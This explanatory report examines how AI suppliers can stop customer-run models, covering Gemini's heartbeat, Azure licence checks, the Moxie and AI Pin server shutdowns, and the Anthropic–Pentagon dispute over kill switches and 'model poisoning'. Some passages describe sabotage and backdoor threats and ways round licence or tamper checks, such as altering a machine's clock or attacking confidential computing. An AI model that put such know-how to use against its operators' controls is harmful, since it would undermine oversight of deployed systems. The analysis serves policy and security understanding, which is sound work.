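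So Google can deliberately cut off a customer, in practice and under its contract, even though it built the heartbeat to protect its weights. That purpose lowers the risk somewhat, because a company that wants to protect its weights has no reason to cut off a customer who is looking after them, and a system designed for this restores service as soon as contact returns. But the customer is still relying on Google's interests and good faith, and on the government's restraint.

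An order like the one Anthropic received would test all three. Google is an American company, and its terms already allow it to suspend service immediately to comply with the law. A bank in Frankfurt running Gemini on its own servers could lose the model about half an hour after Google cut off contact. The legal case for such an order might also be stronger than it was against Anthropic, because Google would have sent a copy of Gemini's weights to Germany, whereas Fable 5's users never received its weights.

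Sellers often describe these systems in terms of sovereignty, and Sambi promises customers "total control over your data". The connected version may well deliver that, since prompts and answers can stay on the premises, but Google keeps much of the control over whether the model runs.

### The air-gapped version has no heartbeat

Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes a private environment that works without internet access. An air-gapped server cannot send a heartbeat to Google, so to stop a model there, Google has to rely on the customer's cooperation, a court or someone who can enter the building.

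Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* still give Google the right to immediately suspend or end a customer's use of its models if the customer breaks the security rules. These rules require locked rooms, access logs and a short list of people who may handle the models. Google may also suspend a customer it merely suspects of extracting parts of a model or of using the service to build a competing product. When the subscription ends, the customer must stop using the software and delete every copy. A government customer must also delete or destroy Google's models.

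For a bank, these terms may be nearly as effective as a heartbeat, because a bank that ignored them could be sued and lose its other Google services. A government that had fallen out with Washington might keep the model running anyway. Google could withhold new versions, but the old one would keep working, though it would become dated. The terms require customers who run the system themselves to install each new release within 30 days of Google's notice. A customer who missed that deadline on a disconnected machine would breach the contract but would not automatically lose the model.

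Google also offers to operate the air-gapped system for the customer. Its staff or contractors could then be close enough to switch the machine off by hand. How much power that gives Google would depend on who employs them and whose orders they follow, and a cautious government would settle both points before signing.

### The Cirrascale appliance

Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, announced in April 2026 that it would offer Gemini in a smaller package through Google Distributed Cloud, either connected or air-gapped (Cirrascale, 2026). The appliance is a single Dell server with eight Nvidia GPUs. It can sit in Cirrascale's data centre or the customer's, and either company may own it, according to VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). It went into preview in April, with general availability expected in June or July.

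Most public information about the model's protections comes from VentureBeat's interview with Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, who was promoting the product. He said that the model is held only in volatile memory, so "as soon as the power is off, the model is gone." Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026) also reports that the model is in memory and not on a hard drive. Driggers told Network World that Google insists on confidential computing because the models are so valuable.

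The appliance also turns itself off if someone tampers with its confidential computing, Driggers said, and records the violation in a lasting marker. It then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google before anyone can use it again, presumably even if an engineer triggered the shutdown by accident. This is harsher than the connected version's shutdown, which ends automatically when the heartbeat returns. But it is not a remote kill switch, because tampering triggers it and Driggers did not describe any way for Google to trigger it remotely.

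The lockout partly makes up for the missing heartbeat. Researchers have published physical attacks on protections of this kind, so a determined attacker with physical access to the machine may be able to defeat them. If a connected server lost contact, Google would notice and the model would shut down half an hour later. Google doesn't monitor an air-gapped appliance, so the appliance has to detect the attack itself.

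The appliance can get a new version of Gemini by connecting briefly to Google over a private line. For customers who never allow an outside connection, Cirrascale can instead take the server away, erase it and deliver another with the new model. Google or Cirrascale could refuse to provide either kind of update. A customer that refused to hand over the old server would still have the old model, at least until the server lost power.

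### After a power cut

If the weights exist only in memory, a power cut erases them, and the appliance must get them back from somewhere. An air-gapped customer's independence depends on how the appliance does this, which Driggers did not explain to VentureBeat.

The appliance may keep an encrypted copy of the model on its drives and unlock it without outside help, once its own hardware has confirmed that nobody has altered the software. The customer could then restart the model without Google, which would have no kill switch. This would fit Driggers's description if he meant that the unencrypted weights are only in memory. Google's air-gapped terms give this some support, because they require customers to guard the "storage media that store Software and Google Models". But those terms cover Google's air-gapped platform in general, and Cirrascale's appliance may work differently.

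The other possibility is that someone has to deliver the weights again after every power cut, over a private line or on a replacement server, as with a new version. The customer would then need Google's or Cirrascale's permission each time. The appliance would therefore have a dead man's switch, with a grace period that lasted until the next power failure. Batteries and generators could extend that period to years, but the customer could never be sure when it would end. A ministry buying the appliance to be independent of American companies would want to see it restart with no outside connection before paying for it.

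On the connected version of Google's platform, a server that reboots while offline cannot, by default, rejoin its cluster (the group of machines it works with) until the connection returns, because it cannot renew its authentication key. Customers can allow offline reboots for up to seven days, according to Google Cloud. Gemini's protected environment also needs attestation, so that setting alone would probably not bring the model back. A storm that cut both the power and the internet would therefore stop Gemini immediately rather than after 30 minutes, and it would stay down until both had returned.

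## Azure AI containers: a billing check that stops the software

Google probably limits Gemini to 30 minutes without contact in order to protect its weights. Microsoft uses a similar mechanism in its Azure AI containers, but to make customers pay for what they use. The models in these containers do routine office work. They transcribe speech, read text aloud, translate, find names and personal details in documents, and extract figures from invoices and receipts.

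A container is a package that holds a program together with everything else it needs, so that it runs the same way on any suitable machine. Most Azure AI containers include the trained model, though translation and some speech containers download theirs separately. Customers get the containers from Microsoft's public registry and run them with Docker, a widely used program for this purpose. For document reading, ordinary processors are enough, and Microsoft recommends eight cores and 24 gigabytes of memory. Customers choose containers mainly for privacy, because their recordings and documents stay on their own machine.

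### The connected version

To start a container, the customer must supply a key that identifies an Azure account, the web address of that account's billing server, and a statement accepting Microsoft's licence terms. Microsoft warns that the container won't start unless all three are valid. Once running, the container reports its usage every 10 to 15 minutes. According to Microsoft's FAQ, each report contains the container's type, version and identification number, the amount of use and the time, but none of the customer's data.

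According to Microsoft's *Install and run containers*, the instructions for the document-reading containers, if a report doesn't get through, the container tries ten times, at the same intervals of 10 to 15 minutes. If every try fails, it keeps running but rejects requests until it can reach the billing server again.

Microsoft doesn't say how long a container keeps working after its last successful report, but the time can be calculated. If that report is at noon and the container tries again every 15 minutes, the first failed try comes at 12:15 and the tenth at 2:30 pm, so the model works for 150 minutes after its last contact. At 10-minute intervals, the tenth try comes at 1:40 pm, after 100 minutes. If the line fails just before a report is due, the customer has a little less time to repair it, 90 minutes at worst.

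This calculation assumes that the first missed report counts as one of the ten tries. In *Billing endpoint cannot reach while starting the disconnected container*, a customer, Mathur (2024), posted an error message that suggests it does. After one failed attempt, the message read "trying 9 more times".

Customers have no right to this grace period. When asked how long a container can run without a connection, Microsoft says only that the containers "are not licensed to run without being connected to Azure". It also doesn't guarantee availability, because it doesn't control the customer's machine.

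The model may also stop sooner. *Running LUIS image on Azure container instanse stops after sometime* (sam, 2021), a customer's July 2021 post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a language container that worked normally for a while and then suddenly stopped. Its log showed that it could not connect to the billing server, even though it was running in Microsoft's own cloud. A Microsoft employee replied that, in their experience, this error appears after 15 minutes or more without contact, which is about the time of one missed report rather than ten. The limit may have been different in 2021 or for that product, or the error may normally appear well before the container stops. A customer who needs to be sure can disconnect the container from the network and time how long it keeps running.

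### How Microsoft can refuse a customer

The billing server can also reject a report it receives. Microsoft's listed reasons include an invalid key, a used-up quota and an account that lacks approval for that container. Each key belongs to one account, so Microsoft should be able to stop one customer's containers by cancelling that customer's keys, without affecting anyone else.

A rejection from the billing server may not stop the software immediately. When Mathur was setting up a container, the server replied with the words "Forbidden" and "OperationBlocked", and the software counted this as the first of ten failures. If a running container counts rejections the same way, a customer whom Microsoft cut off would be able to keep using the model for up to two and a half hours.

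Microsoft can also refuse particular versions of a model. Peters (2025) reports in *Error while running Invoice and General Document docker containers* that two containers that had been working stopped passing the check on 9 April 2025. Microsoft's server returned the message "This container image is expired." The same key still worked for two other document-reading containers, and moving from the eastern United States to central India made no difference. Microsoft tells customers that they can choose when to update their containers, but under its product terms some updates are compulsory, and a container that doesn't get them may stop operating.

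Customers can't always tell from the error why a container has stopped. Peters's log first listed the cause as a key of the wrong kind, and Microsoft warns that an "out of quota" error can simply mean that the container has lost contact with the billing server.

The contract allows Microsoft to cut customers off for reasons unrelated to payment. Microsoft licenses the containers as online services, even when they run on a customer's premises, so its general terms, *For Online Services*, apply. Under these terms, Microsoft may suspend a customer who breaks its acceptable use policy. It may also end a service in a country where special government requirements make the service hard to continue.

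A check built for payment can therefore stop a model just as a safety switch would. If the US government ordered Microsoft to stop supplying translation software to a foreign ministry, Microsoft could have its billing server reject the ministry's key, without writing new code or getting into the ministry's network.

The payment check is much weaker than a safety switch would need to be against an owner determined to get round it. The containers run on ordinary Linux machines, without the protected hardware that Google requires for Gemini. Microsoft's terms forbid customers to work around its technical limits, which is probably enough to deter a company that would rather pay than be sued. To protect its revenue, Microsoft only has to make cheating more trouble than the subscription is worth. A switch meant to stop hostile users from running a dangerous model would have to withstand people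 willing to spend far more.

### The disconnected version

Microsoft lets a few customers run the containers offline. Applicants must have an enterprise agreement or an equivalent, and be what Microsoft calls a strategic customer or partner. They must also show that they need to work offline, for example because their machines have no internet access or because regulations forbid them to send data to the cloud. Microsoft promises a decision within 10 business days, and successful applicants pay for a year in advance.

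According to Microsoft's *Containers in disconnected (offline) environments*, the offline version uses the same software as the connected version but also needs a licence file. The customer downloads this file by starting the container once with an internet connection and the account key. The container then runs offline, recording its usage on a local disk, until the licence expires.

The licence file contains the expiry date and, according to Microsoft, also serves as a key to decrypt certain files inside the container. Removing the licence check is therefore not enough to run the model without a licence, because part of the package would remain unreadable. In February 2025, a speech container Mathur was using could not retrieve the decryption key it needed and failed to start, although the log showed a licence valid until January 2026. Microsoft warns that this kind of failure can happen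 when a customer installs a new version of a container but keeps the old licence file.

Encryption does less to stop a former customer, because an expired licence file presumably still contains the decryption key. If so, only the date check prevents the container from running. The machine's owner controls the code and clock that this check relies on, unless Microsoft has added protections that it doesn't describe.

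To renew the licence, the customer must connect to Microsoft again to get a new licence file. Microsoft states that a container will stop operating if the customer doesn't reactivate it before the licence period ends. In *How to extend validity of disconnected container license* (Ghosh, 2024), a contractor asked in February 2024 for help with a customer's trial of a Chinese speech-recognition container on an air-gapped network. The container displayed a warning that its licence would expire in three days. A Microsoft employee replied that trials last three months, after which the customer must buy an annual licence. The customer could continue the trial by switching to the connected version, but would have had to give up the air gap.

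Other suppliers use similar files. Speechmatics, a speech-recognition company, issues licences for its containers that have start and end dates and need no internet connection. After the end date, the container keeps running but stops transcribing.

### Can Microsoft revoke a licence early?

Microsoft's instructions describe no way to revoke a licence file before it expires, and no cancellation could reach a fully offline machine. When Mathur's speech container produced its log on 5 February 2025, its licence had 344 days left. To stop that customer, Microsoft would have had to wait almost a year or get the customer's cooperation, whereas with a connected container it would have waited a few hours at most.

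Microsoft has much more power under the contract. Its product terms allow it to suspend an offline customer without notice for breaking the rules on these containers. A customer who only stops meeting Microsoft's eligibility criteria gets 12 months' notice, unless security, the law or the system's performance requires faster action. An annual licence would usually expire within those 12 months anyway, but an immediate suspension would depend on the customer complying.

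Microsoft may be so selective about who gets the offline version partly because it can't switch that version off quickly. It can examine applicants beforehand, and because they pay in advance, it doesn't have to meter their use as it happens. The same terms set an intermediate limit for Azure Local, Microsoft's software for running virtual machines on customers' own hardware, which customers must normally connect to the internet at least once every 30 days.

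Microsoft has the most control over an offline customer at renewal, when it can refuse one customer or everyone with an outdated version. In July 2024 a Microsoft contractor explained in *503 Error When Downloading Azure TTS License for Disconnected Containers* (santoshkc, 2024) that some customers could not download licences for their text-to-speech containers because Microsoft had stopped supporting versions 2.19 and earlier on 29 February. Customers still running those versions offline could presumably continue only until their existing licences expired.

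### OpenAI's terms: a duty to delete, with no technical check

A supplier can also rely on the contract alone. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover software that customers install on their own systems, including code and containers. ConductAtlas dates these provisions to 2 June. The customer's licence lasts until the agreement ends or OpenAI gives written notice. The customer must then "permanently delete the Licensed Materials and all copies thereof."

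The provisions mention no heartbeat or expiring licence file, and they don't require the customer to prove that the copies are gone. Microsoft's general terms similarly require customers to uninstall software when their right to use it ends, but they also allow Microsoft to disable the software at that point.

OpenAI probably risks little by trusting its customers to delete the installed software, because the terms let them use it only with OpenAI's own services. A program that sends questions to a hosted model is of little use once OpenAI closes the account, even if the customer keeps it.

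The duty would matter much more if the installed software included a model's weights, because a customer who kept a copy could continue to use the model. OpenAI would have to rely on the customer's good faith or a court, as Google does with air-gapped Gemini, and it could go to court only after finding out that the copy existed.

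## Moxie and the Humane AI Pin: devices that depended on a company's servers

A model can also stop working because the company behind it runs out of money or sells its business. Embodied, which made a talking robot for children called Moxie, lost its funding in December 2024. Two months later Humane, which made a wearable AI assistant, sold its software and patents to HP. Customers' devices stopped working in both cases, though neither company was enforcing a safety rule or obeying an order, as Anthropic was when it withdrew Fable 5.

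### Moxie: a robot that could not talk without the cloud

Embodied designed Moxie for children aged 5 to 10. The robot told jokes, played games and chatted with children about their interests and feelings. The first buyers paid nearly $1,500 in 2021, according to Fortune (2021), and by 2024 the price was $799.

Embodied said in 2020 that 90 per cent of Moxie's processing took place inside the robot, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning*. But by 2024 a large language model was producing Moxie's side of the conversation, and the robot needed a constant connection to reach it, as Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* explained. The AI came from OpenAI, according to the Mozilla Foundation's privacy review, *Moxie Robot*, so Embodied itself relied on a hosted model and had to keep paying for it.

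In the second week of December 2024, Embodied told owners that it was closing. According to its *Closing FAQs*, a lead investor had pulled out of a funding round at the last minute and the company could not find another. Embodied did not know when its servers would shut down, but thought it would probably be "within days". Moxie would then lose all its interactive and learning functions, and parents would lose the companion app. Embodied also said that nobody could reproduce its cloud services on a local machine, which turned out to be too pessimistic.

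Embodied offered no refunds. It said that if the company or its assets were sold, it would try to give priority to people who had bought a robot in the previous 30 days, some of them as a holiday gift, but it guaranteed nothing. Customers paying in instalments had to take up the remaining balance with their lender. The company's terms of service let it end the service at any time without notice, and it called the warning it gave a courtesy. It also supplied a letter to help parents explain the closure to their children. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that some of these conversations between parents and children had gone viral on TikTok.

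### The Humane AI Pin: ten days' notice

The AI Pin was a small computer that people wore on their clothes. It made calls, sent messages and answered spoken questions. It cost $699 when deliveries began in April 2024 and required a $24-a-month plan that included the mobile connection. A customer who bought the cheapest pin at launch and kept it for ten months would have paid about $940 before tax.

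On 18 February 2025, Humane stopped selling the pin and announced that its servers would close at noon Pacific time on 28 February. According to the notice, quoted by the technology blogger Gruber (2025), calls, messages, mobile data, voice commands and AI answers would all stop, and switching to another phone network would not restore them. The pin would keep "offline features like battery level, etc." Engadget reported that Humane also planned to delete all customer data when the servers closed, so owners had ten days to download whatever they wanted to keep.

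Humane refunded customers whose pins had shipped on or after 15 November 2024 if they applied by 27 February. According to Digital Trends, it also cancelled and refunded orders from people who had not yet set up their pins. A customer whose pin had shipped on 14 November got no refund, even though the pin worked for about three and a half months and came with a one-year warranty.

### How a home computer replaced Embodied's servers

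A Microsoft container that loses contact with the billing server still contains a working model and lacks only permission to run it. Moxie and the AI Pin did not contain their language models, so anyone who wanted to revive them had to find a model as well as get past the devices' locks.

Former Embodied engineers built OpenMoxie, a program that stands in for the company's servers. Moxie owners learned of the plan on 20 December 2024, less than two weeks after the closure notice, according to AppleInsider. Embodied released the program in January.

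1. The owner connected the robot to Wi-Fi and let it download a last update from Embodied, which took up to an hour. This update made the robot compatible with OpenMoxie, presumably by letting it accept a server other than Embodied's.

2. The owner installed OpenMoxie on a computer on the same home network. According to the instructions in DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a copy of the published code, even a Raspberry Pi 5 (a small, cheap computer) was enough.

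3. The robot then exchanged messages with this computer instead of with Embodied. Many activities, such as daily missions and reading, were already in the robot's own software and needed only a server to coordinate them, so they worked again. Some newer ones, including Ocean Explorer and Story Maker, did not.

4. When a child spoke, OpenMoxie sent the recording to OpenAI to turn into text, got a reply from one of OpenAI's language models and passed it back to the robot.

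OpenMoxie therefore removed the dependence on Embodied but still relied on another company's hosted model. Each owner needed an OpenAI account and paid OpenAI directly. If OpenAI closed the account, the robot would again lose its ability to converse. But because the code was public, a programmer could change it to use a different company's model or one running on a home computer, whereas previously only Embodied could choose the supplier.

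The rescue depended on Embodied's servers staying on for longer than the company had expected. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* told owners that the servers would close by 30 January 2025, about seven weeks after the first announcement, and that robots without the last update would then stop working. Most robots would have missed the update if the servers had shut down within days. Families who had put Moxie away for the winter probably missed it anyway.

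OpenMoxie was also hard for parents to set up, because they had to install Docker and type commands into a terminal. Embodied had no support staff left and directed people with questions to a Reddit forum. Another company has since acquired the rights to Moxie and reactivates old robots for a monthly subscription. This is easier for families, but it makes them dependent on one company's servers again.

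The AI Pin had no comparable rescue. Humane gave owners ten days' notice before closing the servers, which was little time to build a replacement, and it left the device locked. Adam Gastineau, a developer, spent about 400 hours on PenumbraOS, software that lets people write new programs for the pin. *Adam Gastineau Looks to Bring Humane's Ai Pin Back From the Dead* reports that he found ordinary apps on the pin could not open a network connection. By June 2025 he had an experimental kit for developers, according to Hackaday's *Flopped Humane “AI Pin” Gets An Experimental SDK* (2025), but it was still far from a product that an ordinary owner could use.

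So the most important difference was whether the maker cooperated. Embodied last used its control over the robot's software to give up that control. Humane could presumably have done something similar at any time before 28 February.

A company may hesitate to let its device connect to other servers, because a device that accepts only its maker's server is harder for an intruder to take over. Moxie had a camera and a microphone and was often kept in a child's bedroom. The OpenMoxie instructions tell owners to use a reasonably secure network with a firewall, and Embodied disclaimed all responsibility for the robot's security after the update. Most parents would probably accept that risk if the only alternative were throwing the toy away.

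### Who owes the customer a refund?

Embodied was dissolving and had no money to pay refunds. Humane's case is less clear, because HP paid $116 million for its operating system and patents and hired many of its staff, but did not buy the pin business. Consumer Reports' *Should Humane's Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* (2025) argues that this structure may have let HP avoid responsibility for the pins. A company generally takes on another's legal obligations when the two merge, but often does not when it buys only the other's assets.

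The law has exceptions, such as when a sale of assets amounts to a merger in practice. Consumer Reports thought the Humane deal might qualify because HP was getting the software that ran the pin, Humane's leaders were joining HP, and practically nothing would be left of Humane. The organisation conceded that the answer depended on details of the deal that were not public.

Refunds would have been cheap. The Verge had reported that customers had about 7,000 pins in August 2024. Consumer Reports calculated that even 8,000 refunds at full price would cost $5.6 million, about 5 per cent of what HP paid.

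There was a partial precedent in 2016, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, looked into Nest Labs for shutting down the servers behind a $300 home hub. The hub had still been on sale 18 months earlier. The FTC took no formal action, partly because Nest gave full refunds. This suggests that the agency sees a server closure as a possible breach of consumer law, but it leaves open how long a company has to keep its servers running.

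### Telling buyers how long a product will last

Buyers of such products rarely know how long the maker intends to support them. In September and October 2024, FTC staff looked at 184 connected products in 64 categories, from hearing aids to robot lawn mowers. Most came from lists of recommended or tested products, and cars and computers were left out. The FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024) reports that the web pages for 163 of the products, or 88.6 per cent, did not disclose how long software support would last.

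The staff then searched Google for each product and found nothing for 124 of them. They found no answer in either search for 120 products, about 65 per cent. Some of the answers they did find were unreliable. One product's page promised "lifetime" support, while another page on the same company's site showed that security updates had ended in 2021.

The staff spent at most three minutes on each search and did not open manuals or warranties linked from the product page, so some makers may have disclosed more than the staff found. That still seems a fair test of what a shopper would learn. A bigger limitation for products like Moxie is that the study covered software updates and apps, and a maker could promise five years of updates without promising to keep its server on. A robot whose language model runs on a server stops working when the server is shut down, whereas a light bulb that gets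 no more updates may work for years, though less securely.

The FTC staff argued that a maker may be breaking existing law if it implies its product will last but doesn't disclose how long it will provide the updates the product needs. This may deceive customers, and if the product has a written warranty, the omission may also violate a federal warranty statute.

Europe has gone further, though mainly for phones. An EU regulation requires makers to provide five years of updates for smartphones and tablets that reach the market from 20 June 2025. Centrum.cz's *Pětiletá povinnost aktualizací od EU má trhlinu* (2026) explains that the five years start only when the maker stops selling the model. The EU has no such rule for cars, according to Popa's *Nobody knows how long a software-defined car lasts* (2026). Refresher's *Kupuješ nový smartfón?* describes a broader duty in Slovakia, where an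 amended consumer law requires sellers to tell customers before they buy how long a device will get free updates, but only if the manufacturer or importer has given sellers that information.

In the United States, the main proposals are state bills. In March 2025, Consumer Reports published a model law, the *Connected Consumer Product End of Life Disclosure Act*, which counts "necessary cloud infrastructure" as part of the product. It would require companies to stop selling a product at least a year before they stop supporting it, whereas Humane sold pins until ten days before it closed the servers.

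A New York bill with the same title reached its third reading in the state Assembly in 2026. In a letter supporting it, Consumer Reports (2026) cited an estimate that lost software support and cloud connections had produced at least 130 million pounds (about 59,000 tonnes) of electronic waste since 2014.

California's bill, SB 898, is stricter. According to BillTrack50 (2026), a site that tracks legislation, manufacturers would have to guarantee at least five years of support from the date a product first goes on sale and warn owners six months before support ends. The state Senate passed the bill in May 2026, and it was still pending in July, when Roepel (2026) wrote about it in *This State Wants To Make It Illegal For Tech Companies To Hide*.

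California did adopt a different law, SB 867, which the governor signed in September 2026. It bans the sale of toys containing companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can keep up a relationship with the user. National Law Review's *California AI Toy Bill Brings Software Behavior Into Product Safety* (2026) notes that content filters and parental controls would not exempt a toy. The ban would probably cover a new Moxie, but it doesn't help families whose robot has lost its server.

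Disclosure rules would have helped Humane's customers more than Embodied's. Humane had a buyer paying $116 million, so it could have afforded six months of servers or a refund for everyone. Embodied could have promised five years of service in good faith and still run out of money, and a fine does little to deter a company that is dissolving. To protect customers from a bankruptcy, a law would have to make the company prepare while it was still solvent, for example by setting money aside for refunds or by leaving a tested replacement server and a final update with a third party. These preparations would add to the cost of every device, and a start-up might struggle to pay for them, but the technical work may be modest, since a group of former employees had OpenMoxie ready in a matter of weeks.

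## Claude on Pentagon networks: a dispute over whether a kill switch exists

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, argued that Anthropic might disable its Claude models in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic said under oath that it had no way to do this, and the government dropped the claim. The government still won one of the two court cases that followed, on the ground that Anthropic shapes its models before delivering them.

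### The quarrel over permitted uses

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Many now use Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national-security customers and offers only to those working in classified environments, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*. Anthropic supplies the models, and defence contractors and cloud companies put them on the Pentagon's systems. AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) cites a WIRED report that the Pentagon used Claude to analyse data, write memos and help draw up battle plans.

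The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of what happened next. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

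On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, threatening otherwise to designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

A supply-chain risk designation lets the Secretary exclude a supplier whose products might compromise defence systems. Hegseth relied on two statutes that define that risk differently. One covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system, while the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that any person will sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic challenged the designation under the first statute before Lin in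 San Francisco and the one under the second before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

### From a shutdown in battle to a poisoned update

The government's technical case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael finished it on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the result. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude, or change its behaviour, during a military operation if it felt the Pentagon had crossed the company's red lines. He also warned of back doors (hidden ways into a system) and of "drift", a decline in the model's performance as Anthropic introduced new data. He did not explain how Anthropic would do any of this on a Pentagon network.

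In a declaration to Lin's court on 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he left this out and discussed only the risk from updates. In the summer, government lawyers described the threat as "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would deliver a new version with harmful behaviour already trained into it. They wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern".

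To shut down a running model, Anthropic would need a way to reach it or a permission the model depends on that it could withhold. A poisoned update would require neither once installed, but the Pentagon would have to accept and install it first. Lin treated the government's shift from shutdowns to poisoned updates as a sign that it was looking for reasons after the fact. That is a fair inference, since the shutdown had been the memo's main point, but it doesn't settle whether the worry about updates is sound.

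Michael also accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto". He said that at a December 2025 meeting, the company's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in one operation. Anthropic did nothing to stop that use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon the company had no objection to it.

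### A static model that Anthropic cannot reach

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, replied in a sworn declaration, which the company quoted at length in its opening brief to the D.C. Circuit in April. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), it has "no back door or remote kill switch", and its staff "cannot log into a Department system to modify or disable a running model". He described how a model gets onto a classified system:

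1. Anthropic trains the model and hands it to the Pentagon or to a defence contractor.

2. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

3. If the Pentagon approves the model, it goes into use inside a secure government network. From then on the model is static, so it can't drift, and Anthropic can't send changes to it without the Pentagon's knowledge.

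4. To change how the model behaves, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which goes through the same tests.

Anthropic also can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance and weapons are therefore contract terms. If a commander ignored them, Anthropic would not know, though the model's training might lead it to refuse some requests.

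If Anthropic cannot shut down a deployed model, as Ramasamy says, then the model has no phone-home requirement, such as a heartbeat or an expiring licence from the company. On his account, the Pentagon's copy is much more like air-gapped Gemini than the hosted Fable 5.

Michael pointed out in a later declaration that Anthropic engineers with security clearances might work on a deployed model. Anthropic replied that they could do so only with the Pentagon's permission and under its supervision. An engineer with that access could presumably still do damage, as any contractor's employee could, so the Pentagon's protection depends on whom it admits and how closely it watches them.

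The other qualification is that a contractor may well be able to stop Claude if it operates the servers for the Pentagon, as Amazon does for models on Bedrock. This would be a kill switch in the ordinary sense, but the contractor would hold it rather than Anthropic, so removing Anthropic from the supply chain would leave it in place for the next model.

### What the government conceded

The government had its first chance to contradict Ramasamy in court on 24 March. According to S&P Global, its lawyer, Eric Hamilton, did not dispute that Anthropic cannot alter or cut off Claude once it is on government systems. He conceded that the government had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model there without the Pentagon's consent, and said an audit was under way. Lin asked why someone who questioned how things worked would be suspected of planning to "build in a kill switch". Two days later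 she temporarily blocked the government's measures.

By August, the government had still not claimed that its audit found anything malicious, and it accepted that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government's position is better evidence than Ramasamy's declaration alone. He works for a company that expected the designation to cost it billions of dollars in 2026, whereas the Pentagon controlled the systems, was looking for a fault and had good reason to announce one.

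The Pentagon's conduct also suggests it did not expect a sudden shutdown. Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to keep supplying its services for up to six months while the Pentagon found a replacement. On 4 March, two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The agencies that cut off access to Claude that spring did it themselves. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it for its staff, and Department of Homeland Security leaders ordered firewall rules against it.

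Lin found no reasoning that led from open disagreement to secret sabotage. Anthropic similarly argued that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms and stayed in the supply chain. This argument is persuasive about the company's intentions in February, but less reassuring about a relationship that may last for years, during which either side's leaders could change. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". But Anthropic could not enforce a new contractual red line on a classified network any more easily than the old ones.

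### What Anthropic could still withhold

The D.C. Circuit's judges were more interested in models the Pentagon did not yet have. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer to forget about "the kill switch in real time", because the Pentagon still had a model whose behaviour it could not predict. He added that it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the one the Pentagon would need in three months, since AI would be "totally different" by then. He and Judge Neomi Rao both raised the opacity of AI models, meaning nobody can fully tell from a model's weights how it will behave. The third judge, Karen Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice.

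Katsas was right that isolation protects only the copy a customer already has. Anthropic could refuse to supply its next model, stop helping with faults in the current one, or decline to renew the contract. These steps would put pressure on the Pentagon but would not stop the model it was already running.

If Anthropic had refused in March to supply anything more, Claude would have worked as well in April as it had in March. The Pentagon's loss would have grown each month as newer models came out elsewhere, but it would have been at most the gap between the model Anthropic would have supplied and the best one available from another vendor. Officials had described Claude as "far and away the best" model, which suggests a large gap. However, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, and if he did, the company's bargaining power was modest.

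For the customer, the main advantage of slow pressure is time to respond. Hegseth allowed six months for the move to another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with it. A kill switch used in the middle of an operation would leave no time. A customer can also prepare for slow pressure in its contract, for example by securing a minimum period of support and the right to keep using any model it has received. Without that right, it might have to delete a working model or breach the agreement. A government also has options that a company doesn't, such as the Defense Production Act.

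Poisoned updates are easier to guard against than the government suggested, because the government doesn't dispute that it decides when to install a new model. The Pentagon can keep using the old model while it tests both on the same tasks, and reject the new one if it performs worse or refuses more. But it would have to rely on an ageing model during testing, and a commander who urgently needed the new model's abilities might be tempted to cut the tests short. Katsas's remark about three months suggests that this could happen often.

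### Could the Pentagon prove that no switch exists?

Ramasamy states that there is no kill switch, and a cautious customer would want to check this. How thoroughly the customer can check depends on where a switch might be hidden.

A kill switch that depends on contact with the supplier is the easiest kind to find. The customer can put a copy of the model on a machine with no outside connection and see whether it keeps working. Google's connected version of Gemini would fail this test within about half an hour. A model with a one-year licence would pass at first, so the tester would also need to set the machine's clock forward several years. Restarting the machine while it is still disconnected would show whether the model needs outside permission to load.

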